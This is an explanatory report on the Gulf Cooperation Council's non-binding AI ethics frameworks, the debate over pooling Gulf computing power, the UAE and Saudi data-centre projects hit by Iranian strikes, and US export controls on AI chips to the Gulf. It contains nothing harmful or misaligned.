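# The Gulf Cooperation Council's Joint AI Agenda and the Debate over a Gulf Compute Hub

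## What has the Gulf Cooperation Council agreed on AI, and where do its smaller members stand?

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) is a regional organisation of six Arab monarchies: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. They founded it in 1981 to coordinate their economies, diplomacy and defence. Oil and gas still fund much of their governments' spending, and all six now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as an industry that could replace part of that revenue. In February 2026, the Council's Secretary General, Jasem Albudaiwi, told a meeting in Kuwait that AI should contribute $260 billion a year to the six economies by 2030 (GCC General Secretariat, 2026). That figure is a forecast, and his office has an interest in being optimistic. In an earlier speech, he put the members' investment in AI so far at tens of billions of dollars, with plans for hundreds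 of billions by 2030 (GCC General Secretariat, 2025).

The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council have jointly written guidance on how to use AI, but individual states have struck the large deals for chips and data centres with Washington and American companies. The debate over whether the Gulf should become a "compute hub" is therefore about states that make these purchases separately, even though they plan together.

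Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built for this work. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres. Training a large model uses a great many chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips per request, but requests continue for as long as the model has users.

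Owners seldom publish how many chips they have, so the industry measures a data centre by the electric power it can draw. One megawatt runs and cools several hundred current AI chips, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. The measure is rough because a megawatt of servers holding bank records counts the same as a megawatt of GPUs, and announcements often add planned megawatts to working ones. A compute hub is a place that hosts large-scale AI computing for users at home and abroad.

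### How the Council decides

The heads of state sit in the Supreme Council, the GCC's highest body. Under the GCC's Charter, the Supreme Council's decisions on substantive matters need the agreement of every member that votes. A Ministerial Council of foreign ministers and committees of ministers responsible for particular fields sit below it. A General Secretariat in Riyadh serves all these bodies.

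In practice, these ministerial committees cannot bind a member. A committee can approve a common text, but the text becomes law in Kuwait, for example, only when Kuwait enacts it, and the GCC has no counterpart to the European Commission, which can take a member state to court. Many GCC texts are also labelled "guiding", which leaves each government free to follow them or not. Oman Observer's *GCC initiates steps for a joint action on economic reforms* gives an example from outside technology, a common fisheries law that the members agreed to keep applying "on a guiding basis" until the end of 2025.

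The communiqué of the 46th summit, held in Bahrain on 3 December 2025, suggests that AI ranks below several other joint projects. The leaders approved a joint civil aviation authority, a general agreement on a Gulf railway and unified rules for jointly owned real estate, but no AI measures (GCC General Secretariat, 2025). They "reviewed the views" of the Advisory Commission, which studies questions for them, on unified AI policies and legislation, in an item that also covered natural disasters. Bahrain's programme of projects for its year in the chair went to the member states to study under their own procedures. The customs union, which the six members launched in 2003, still had requirements outstanding, and the leaders asked for a timetable "as soon as possible".

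On the same day, the leaders went a little further in a broader political statement, the Sakhir Declaration. According to the GCC General Secretariat, they called for cooperation on AI within "a joint GCC strategy" and backed shared systems for digital payments and cloud services, meaning computing that customers rent over the internet. This was the closest the leaders came that day to endorsing shared computing, but it was still not very close, because a shared cloud for government paperwork can run on ordinary servers without AI chips.

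### The ethics manual

The joint work on AI began in June 2021 with a team for AI and emerging technologies, which the General Secretariat proposed and the Ministerial Committee for Digital Government (then the committee for e-government) approved. In his October 2025 speech, Albudaiwi credited the team with the Guiding Manual on the Ethics of AI Use, a framework for AI in public services, and a framework for using AI in climate prediction and disaster management.

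Bahrain's police chief, Tariq Al Hassan, described the manual as a Bahraini initiative dating from 2023 when he chaired a meeting of the same committee in October 2026, according to Akhbar Al Khaleej's *خلال ترؤسه الاجتماع العاشر للجنة الوزارية للحكومة الرقمية بدول مجلس التعاون* (2026). The ministers had reviewed a draft guideline at their seventh meeting, in Muscat, according to Oman Observer's *GCC ministerial committee meeting discusses AI ethics*.

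Bahrain then adopted its own initiative as national guidance on 27 July 2025, together with a national AI policy. iGA's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025), the announcement by the country's Information & eGovernment Authority, gives four core principles:

- preserving human autonomy
- ensuring that systems are safe and reliable
- promoting justice and non-discrimination
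- protecting privacy and data security

The wider values alongside these are human dignity, Islamic principles, the GCC's national identity, regional cooperation, care for the environment and human well-being. Most of this would fit in any government's AI principles, but the references to Islam and Gulf identity are local.

Members apparently have no obligations under the manual unless they choose to take them on. Its title includes the word "guiding", and Bahrain, which proposed the text, still needed a separate national act to bring it into use. Neither Albudaiwi nor iGA mentions a duty to report or a body that checks compliance. In Bahrain the manual works alongside binding statutes, such as the Personal Data Protection Law, and a citizen with a complaint would have to rely on those statutes.

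### The prosecutors' document

On 16 October 2023, the attorneys general and public prosecutors of the six states met in Muscat and adopted an ethics document for AI in their own work. QNA's *GCC Attorneys General, Public Prosecutors Approve Ethics Document for AI* (2023) reported that the document was intended as a regulatory framework and had ten principles. The published version, the GCC General Secretariat's *وثيقة أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في أعمال النيابة العامة والادعاء العام* (2023), lists eight: fairness, oversight, transparency, explainability, security, human values, sustainability and privacy. Its preface offers them to members as non-binding guidance.

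The articles require a member of the prosecution to take the decision, and nobody may force the parties to accept one made by an AI system. Prosecutors may not blame the software for a wrong decision, and there must be a procedure for challenging automated decisions and identifying who was responsible at each stage. If AI has helped with a penal order or a settlement, the prosecution must tell the parties, who can then ask for an explanation. Operators must test their data for bias and quickly shut down any system found to produce it. Another provision covers measuring the environmental effect of data centres' energy use.

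The drafters labelled the document "non-binding" at the front but used "must" nearly throughout. None of the nine articles provides for an inspector or a penalty. The document gained force in Bahrain through Resolution 13 of 2024, an order by the country's attorney general. The Daily Tribune's *GCC endorses Bahrain’s ethical framework for AI* describes the order as applying to prosecutions across the GCC. That cannot be right if it means legal force, because Bahrain's attorney general has authority only over Bahraini prosecutors.

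The six member states take the same approach in their national strategies. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) compared them in *AI Governance in the GCC States* and found "soft regulation", meaning strategies and ethical principles in place of binding rules. They doubted that anyone could enforce the principles. Albudaiwi acknowledged a similar problem across the bloc, naming the "absence of unified legislative standards" first among the remaining challenges.

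In 2025, senior e-government officials from the six states met in Kuwait and gave Bahrain the lead on a unified GCC AI strategy, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain to Lead Unified GCC AI Strategy Following Key eGovernment Summit*. That October, Albudaiwi said a "guiding strategy" was still in preparation. A year later, Al Hassan welcomed the approval of a Gulf guiding strategy along with the ethics manual. This is almost certainly the same strategy. If so, the six states now have a common AI strategy that they can choose whether to follow.

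### The call to pool computing

At a GCC ministerial meeting in Bahrain on 18 October 2026, the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, called on members to create a shared digital network and pool their computing resources so that they could compete better internationally. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia urges GCC to integrate digital networks, computing power* (2026) reported the proposal alongside figures for Saudi Arabia's own growth. The country's data-centre capacity was projected to rise nearly sevenfold, from 68 megawatts in 2021 to at least 467 in 2026, on investment of over $14.9 billion. The projected 467 megawatts is less than a tenth of the 5 gigawatts that the UAE plans for a single campus, and it covers data centres in general, with no separate figure for AI chips.

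A year earlier, in September 2025, Alswaha told the same committee that the members had a "golden opportunity" for digital integration and AI partnerships, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Stresses Importance of Gulf Integration in Technology, AI* (2025). The move from partnerships to pooled computing was new.

The other members have said little publicly in response. In the host country, Gulf Daily News covered the meeting under the headline *Call to enhance GCC postal and telecom co-operation* (2026). The headline is thin evidence, but it fits the venue. Alswaha was addressing the Ministerial Committee for Post and Telecommunications, while the AI team and the ethics manual belong to the committee for digital government. The latter met in Bahrain on 29 October, eleven days after his speech. Qatar's minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, spoke there in favour of joint digital government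 projects, but Gulf Times' *Qatar Participates in 10th meeting of GCC Ministerial Committee for digital government* (2026) does not mention pooled computing. Al Hassan, who chaired the meeting, argued that Iran's attacks on data centres and internet lines had made digital infrastructure part of the region's security system.

Pooling could mean that the members lend each other spare capacity over a common network, or that they pay jointly for one large cluster and divide up its time. A network would help with running finished models, because each request can go to whichever site has room. Training is harder to spread out because the chips exchange results constantly, so operators put them in one place or join a few sites with very high-capacity dedicated links. Six modest clusters in six countries therefore can't replace one large cluster for training. A member would have to host that cluster,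 and the others would have to accept using one outside their own borders.

In November 2025, a committee of GCC e-learning officials proposed a unified Gulf large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, according to Saudi Arabia's National eLearning Center (NeLC, 2025). A common model would give the six member states a reason to share a training cluster. They would also have to agree on who hosts the cluster and who keeps the finished model.

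The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, has proposed building national systems first and connecting them later, which postpones the hardest of these questions. This suits governments that do not want to wait for a unanimous vote. But by the time the national systems are finished, each will have its own suppliers, security rules and obligations to Washington, which may make them harder to connect than they would have been at the start.

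### Riyadh, May 2025

Most of those obligations date from one week in May 2025. On 14 May President Donald Trump met the GCC's leaders at a summit in Riyadh, where the public remarks focused on Iran, Gaza and Syria. The week's AI agreements were national, and the leaders announced no comparable AI project for the six members as a group. Saudi Arabia's new state-backed company Humain announced purchases of Nvidia chips the day before the summit, and the UAE and the United States unveiled their 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi the day after. Qatar signed its own package with Trump in Doha on the evening of the 14th, centred on aircraft and defence.

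The United States licenses advanced chips to particular buyers, so Gulf states would probably need American consent, as well as one another's, to share them across borders.

### Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

Qatar has the most money to put behind a national plan. In December 2025 Qai, an AI company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), announced a $20 billion partnership with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield to build AI infrastructure. The partners intend to invest this money in projects both in Qatar and in other countries, so the total does not show how much compute will be built in Qatar.

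Kuwait has relied on Microsoft, a hyperscaler (a company that runs cloud data centres worldwide). In March 2025 Microsoft and the Kuwaiti government announced that they intended to set up a cloud region (a group of data centres serving one area) in Kuwait that would offer AI services. But Kuwait is short of electricity, and the government resorted to scheduled power cuts in 2024 and 2025. A large AI data centre draws power day and night, including on summer afternoons when air conditioners are running.

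Bahrain, which the six member states chose to lead their common AI strategy, adopted a policy in 2017 of preferring rented cloud computing for government. It was the first nationwide policy of its kind in the region, and Amazon opened a cloud region in Bahrain in 2019. A government committee set up in 2023 worked through 177 possible uses of AI, but the Kingdom of Bahrain's *UNESCO’s Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology Report* (2025), an assessment made with the UN's education, science and culture agency, still advised the country in November 2025 to "finalize and implement" its national AI strategy. The report also found gaps in coordination between government bodies, in data sharing and in advanced research and skills.

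Oman's national programme for AI and advanced digital technologies runs from 2024 to 2026. The country has announced no compute project on the scale of its neighbours'. Its coastline is useful because most of it lies outside the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which ships and undersea cables reach the other Gulf ports. Several international cables already land on Oman's coast.

The case for pooling computing power is fairly strong for Bahrain and Oman. Neither is likely to build a cluster large enough to train a leading model, and a share in someone else's would cost much less than trying to build one. Bahrain's government is used to renting its computing. Oman could offer cable routes and sites away from the strait in exchange for time on the pool's chips. Kuwait could run AI services on a neighbour's electricity. All three would have somewhere to move their work if a strike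 or a fault took out a data centre at home. The six members have a precedent in their linked electricity grids, which they use largely to cover one another's outages.

The drawbacks of a shared computing pool concern control. A Kuwaiti ministry that ran its records through a Saudi cluster would need to know whose law protected them, and the only guidance is the members' common privacy framework. It would also need to know whose work took priority when the chips were fully used, which would most likely be the host's. Qatar has particular reason to worry, because Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut off relations with it and closed their borders and airspace to it from June 2017 to January 2021. Qatari gas kept flowing through an undersea pipeline to the UAE the whole time, so the episode does not settle whether shared computing would survive a similar dispute. But Qatar was the supplier of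 that gas, and it would more likely be a customer in a computing pool with its largest clusters in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. With $20 billion to invest, Qatar can afford to avoid that position.

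## What are the UAE and Saudi Arabia building, and what limits it?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia, which would probably host the largest clusters in any Gulf pool, have together announced plans for about 11 gigawatts of AI computing, but very little of it was running at the start of December 2026. Each gigawatt takes years to build and requires a power supply and more than $30 billion.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

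On 15 May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the 5-gigawatt UAE-US AI Campus, which builds on a framework between the two governments called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE promised to stop advanced technology from reaching unapproved users, and both governments promised stricter checks on who rents the machines. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserves the computing for American hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers". The campus would therefore be in the UAE but mainly serve American companies, which could sell its services to customers up to 3,200 kilometres away.

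The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The American sites belong to Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that leads the project. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster. The research group Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips while OpenAI uses them.

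The date for the first 200 megawatts has slipped. In May 2025, OpenAI expected them in 2026. That December, the head of the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala promised them for the third quarter of 2026, The National reported in *Stargate UAE’s first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By September 2026, Khazna was promising the fourth quarter, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

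On 23 November 2026, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in Epoch AI's data centre directory, still listed the site at zero megawatts and projected 200 for December. The entry's newest satellite image was a year old, so the zero is weak evidence of the buildings' current state. But neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced that the machines are on, and both would have every reason to announce it. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, although the old image showed no clear sign of work beyond the first two buildings.

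The UAE has an established data-centre industry. The bank Emirates NBD counted 358 megawatts in operation across 35 sites, almost all of it in use, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM. The bank expected about 950 megawatts by 2028. That total is too small to include all of Stargate UAE, so its analysts either left out much of the cluster or expected it to come later. G42 has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026).

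### Humain

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025. The state oil company Saudi Aramco has since bought 49 percent and the fund has kept 51, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts in the long run. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) put its 2030 target at 1.9 gigawatts in May, but by November the company was aiming for 3.

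Humain has signed with several American suppliers at once:

- It announced up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years.
- AMD, Nvidia's main rival, agreed in May 2025 to supply 500 megawatts of computing over five years, in a plan worth up to $10 billion.
- AMD, Humain and the network-equipment maker Cisco announced a joint venture that November for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, starting with 100 megawatts.
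- Amazon committed $5 billion to an AI hub in the kingdom. In September 2026 it put a smaller number on the first stage, up to 50 megawatts by 2028.

These figures probably overlap, since an order for chips and the data centre to house them can appear as separate deals. Adding them up would overstate the programme's size.

The steps taken in autumn 2026 were smaller and more concrete. In October Humain announced 84 megawatts of computing with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The Dutch cloud company Nebius became the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, the new city on the Red Sea coast, by signing a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The campus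 is under construction and should open in phases from late 2027 and reach 360 megawatts. In Riyadh, Humain invited bids to build a 100-megawatt data centre for about $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

In November the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund agreed to provide $667 million, the first money under a January framework that could supply up to $1.2 billion towards 250 megawatts of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE costs $37.9 billion for a gigawatt, including chips. At that price 250 megawatts would cost about $9.5 billion, and the full $1.2 billion would cover roughly an eighth of it. Humain was also trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, so the financing was still incomplete.

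### From megawatts to chips

The Nvidia plan covers about 27,000 chips for 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1 gigawatt would support roughly 320,000 of them. The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that a cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Merit Street Media's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. That is 1.9 kilowatts per chip, but a whole site also has to power its cooling, storage and networks, so the 3.1-kilowatt figure is safer for comparing sites.

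| Project | Stage in early December 2026 | Capacity | Chips at 3.1 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's long-term plan | Announced | 6 GW | 1.9 million |
| UAE-US AI Campus, all phases | Announced, design under review | 5 GW | 1.6 million |
| Humain's Neom campus | Under construction | 360 MW | 116,000 |
| Humain's programme with the infrastructure fund | Partly financed | 250 MW | 80,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first buildings | Under construction, no confirmed operation | 200 MW | 64,000 |

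In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain. Together those chips would use about 220 megawatts, or 2 percent of the 11 gigawatts that the two countries have announced. G42's share would use little more than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. Deliveries lagged behind the approvals. Only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 before July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025.

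In July 2026, a US rule removed most of the licensing limits on the UAE, but by then Khazna was building in a war zone.

### The attacks on Amazon, and the redesign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of March, Iranian strikes damaged two data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that all three took direct hits and that banks, payment firms and delivery apps lost service. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, wrote that Iran "struck" the two Emirati sites but "damaged" the one in Bahrain, so a near miss may have caused the damage there.

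Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on Bahrain was deliberate and concerned the site's support for the American military. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, but Amazon declined to comment on the claim. An attacker can disable a site without hitting the servers, because chillers and generators stand in the open and a site that loses enough cooling has to shut down.

Later that month Amazon reported further disruption in Bahrain, according to Egypt Independent (2026). In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

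The ceasefire collapsed in July. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had hit Amazon's Bahrain cloud region, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). Fattah and colleagues described satellite images showing damage to two Amazon data centres there, which supports the claim.

Accounts differ on how badly the strikes hurt Amazon. Just Security's contributors wrote in July that its servers in both countries had been offline since early March. In updates reported in September by Reuters and by Fattah and colleagues, Amazon described service as disrupted and told customers to avoid the affected parts of the network. Amazon has a commercial reason to play down the damage, but it also knows which machines are running, so "disrupted" is the better-supported description. Six months of disruption is still very long for a business whose customers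 pay for reliable service.

The damage was long-lasting, but in March the research firm DC Byte found that the war had affected only a handful of the 233 data centres it counted in the Gulf. At least one developer, the London company Pure Data Centre Group, still paused all its Middle Eastern investments after a strike damaged one of its facilities, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*.

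In September, six people familiar with the Abu Dhabi campus told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The new design would also include interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling. The first phase would go ahead at the current site with some added protection.

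G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the project's specifics were under continuous review. G42 did not deny the account of Reuters' sources, who more or less described work on the first gigawatt proceeding as planned while the plan for the other four changes. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final design or how that design would affect the cost.

Dispersal would also make the campus less useful for training the largest models, though not for running finished ones.

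### What the war does to returns

Before the war, speed was the UAE's best selling point. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries. It estimated that a major project took 22 months to start running in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Mainly for that reason, the Emirati site was worth 3.5 percent more over its life. A year's delay would cost an American site about $550 million, more than a doubling of its electricity price would.

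Just Security's article, two of whose contributors had published that model, applied it to the war under what they called relatively conservative assumptions:

- Construction takes six months longer.
- Building costs other than computer equipment rise by 10 percent because of shipping trouble.
- War insurance costs 0.5 percent of the capital invested each year.

Under those assumptions, the UAE falls behind the United States, by about 1.7 percent in the full model. In a longer war, with a year's delay, building costs up 20 percent and insurance at 1 percent, the gap widens to 7.8 percent and the UAE drops to sixth of the ten countries.

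The insurance assumption looks low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that is a yearly price, it is five to ten times what they assumed. A 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's prices, so insuring it fully would cost $190 million a year. In the model, such a site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so an owner could pay even this raised price with about one month's income, provided that the customers came.

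Customer demand is therefore the larger worry. In the model, a 5 percent change in revenue changes a site's value by about 8.5 percent, more than the entire gap in the long-war case. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Khazna says it has seen no slowdown in demand. Hardening the buildings is a smaller concern. A security firm that sells blast-proof panels estimated that it adds 5 to 7 percent to the cost.

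Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, argues that the attacks need not end the build-out. The Gulf still has capital and energy, it is close to users in South Asia and East Africa, and its state investors can wait decades for a return. Soliman also argues that states often invest more in an industry when it is under threat, as Taiwan did with semiconductors, and points to air defence. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones in the war, and about 94 to 95 percent of them failed to hit anything.

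The argument about capital is persuasive when applied to the governments. Humain and G42 kept building through the war, and state funds can accept a return a few percent below what Texas offers. Soliman concedes that the hyperscalers answer to shareholders and are less patient, although Gulf states often reduce the companies' risk by paying for the projects.

Defenses that intercepted about 95 percent of missiles and drones still let 403 through, and damage to three buildings disrupted Amazon's regional service for months. Soliman's own remedies include spreading capacity over several sites and adding spare power and cooling, and the UAE is now considering similar measures. The build-out can probably survive, but it would be more expensive and more spread out than the one the UAE announced in 2025.

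### Energy, water and emissions

Soliman also calls the Gulf's energy the cheapest and most abundant on the planet. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* puts industrial tariffs in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi at 5 to 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a fifth to a seventh of the British average. But subsidies help keep Gulf tariffs low, and British electricity is expensive. The United States is a more important competitor, and *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the research organisation GovAI, found that energy was cheaper there than in the UAE and total costs were about the same. GovAI treats its estimates as provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE.

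Cheap power would not make much difference in any case. Under the baseline assumptions of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, electricity costs less than 5 percent of an American AI data centre's revenue. In *AI and Energy*, Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues found that costs in Saudi Arabia depend most on how fully the operator uses the machines and how efficient the machines are, and only moderately on the electricity tariff.

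Abundant power is a better argument, up to a point. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That is consistent with annual demand of about 175 terawatt-hours, since five gigawatts running all year would consume about 44.

The Commerce Department said the campus would have nuclear, solar and gas power. The UAE's four reactors at Barakah can produce 5.6 gigawatts. The campus would need nearly all of that, but other customers already use it. Solar panels need storage to run a data centre at night. Abu Dhabi is building a plant that combines 5.2 gigawatts of panels with batteries to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock, and the full campus would need five such plants. Gas would probably have to cover much of the difference, at least in the early years.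 The UAE's main advantage is that officials can tell state-owned utilities to connect an AI site first.

Saudi Arabia has no nuclear plant and still burns oil as well as gas for electricity. Alshehri and colleagues warn that rapid building could cause local bottlenecks on its grid unless developers coordinate early with the utilities. Forecasts for the region are well below the announcements. Elborai, Harneja and Hage expect data-centre capacity in the six GCC states to grow from 1 gigawatt to at least 4 over five years, and to use 3 to 5 percent of the states' electricity in 2030. Soliman counts 8 to 10 gigawatts of planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar alone.

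Heat raises a data center's electricity bill because chillers use more power when the air outside is above 40°C. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the extra cost at about $60 million over the life of a 100-megawatt site, compared with one in a cool country such as Finland. That is under 1 percent of the site's value. The extra demand is a bigger problem for the grid than for the owner because it comes at the summer peak.

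Water use depends on the cooling system, which Epoch AI lists as unknown for Stargate UAE. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025) names water among the main issues for the UAE's data centres, and the country gets nearly all its drinking water from desalination. Evaporative cooling uses about 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, according to a commonly used American average. At that rate the full campus would need around 216 million litres a day, roughly a quarter of the output of Abu Dhabi's large Taweelah desalination plant. Desalinating that water would add less than 1 percent to the campus's electricity use. Closed systems avoid most of the water use but generally need more power in hot weather. In wartime, they would also mean the campus did not have to depend on a coastal plant within Iran's range.

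Emissions are harder to fit within the UAE's climate pledge. An efficient gas plant releases 0.35 to 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a 5-gigawatt campus that ran entirely on gas would account for 15 to 18 million tonnes a year. The UAE has pledged to cut its greenhouse-gas emissions to about 104 million tonnes by 2035, and the campus would take up around a sixth of that. If gas supplied only half the power, the campus's emissions would be half as large. American companies would do most of the computing, but the emissions would count against the UAE's pledge because countries report what their own power stations emit.

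## How does the United States control AI chips sent to the Gulf, and what has it asked about China?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to any of the six GCC states. Since July 2026 it has exempted a short list of buyers in the UAE. The US government has also pressed the Gulf's main AI companies to drop Chinese suppliers and deny Chinese customers access to the chips.

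### How a licence works

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their speed. Each chip's score, called total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more fall into the strictest category. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800. BIS also controls some slower AI chips and the servers that contain them. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but BIS claims authority over the chips because the factories use American technology.

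The exporter, usually Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud company equipping its own site, applies for the licence. The application names the buyer and the final user. As of August 2026 it also had to state the shipment's total computing power, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US trade regulations. BIS sends the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the case goes up through committees of officials and can reach the president. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time officials spend waiting for more information.

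Officials can attach detailed conditions to an approval. For example, under a January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, a seller may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and each shipment needs an independent test before it leaves the United States.

### The 2023 rule and the Diffusion Rule

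The United States cut off most sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries from 17 November 2023. The bureau still aimed to keep the technology from China's military, and it worried that chips sold elsewhere would end up in China. It used its existing country groups to choose the countries. All six GCC members were in Group D:4, a list drawn up over missile technology, so exporters now needed a licence to send them the chips.

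The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies outside China. According to a legal note on Mondaq, any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has since needed a licence for these chips, wherever it takes delivery. Alibaba, for example, would need one to order these chips from Nvidia for a site in Dubai.

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. This AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while sales to countries under an American arms embargo were almost entirely blocked. The six Gulf states were in the middle tier with most other countries. Each country in that tier had a basic allocation through 2027 equal to about 50,000 H100s.

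Companies that met strict security standards could go beyond the allocation. American hyperscalers could place up to 25 percent of their AI computing outside the allied countries, according to CustomsMobile, and up to 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The rule also introduced controls on the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

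BIS announced on 13 May 2025, as Trump's Gulf tour began, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The rule's caps no longer applied, but buyers in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi still needed a licence. The law firm Covington explains that BIS went back to enforcing the licence requirement as it stood before January 2025, which already covered the Gulf.

### Microsoft and G42

Under Biden, the United States began offering access to American chips in exchange for distance from China, starting with G42. G42 had worked with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, and with the Chinese genetics company BGI. Its investment fund had held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42 over alleged links to Chinese military companies, which G42 denied. By then G42's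 chief executive, Peng Xiao, had said that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The fund said in February that it had sold its Chinese holdings.

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies signed an assurance agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. G42 committed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations and to apply safeguards to the technology it received. The companies did not publish the agreement, so outsiders cannot check G42's actions against its terms.

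This arrangement made Microsoft a supervisor of G42 as well as an investor in it. Microsoft has a strong reason to keep G42 within the rules, because both companies could lose their licences after a scandal. But it would also lose money by reporting a breach.

Microsoft received chips for its own Emirati data centres before G42 did. It disclosed in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up in the UAE the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older model. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400.

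### The approvals of November 2025

The Commerce Department almost certainly approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for "both companies" of "the equivalent of up to 35,000" chips, which could mean 35,000 in total. However, Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported from an emailed statement the same day that the number applied to each company, and Varma agrees. Just Security's contributors also estimated that the approvals would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, which is consistent with 35,000 chips each.

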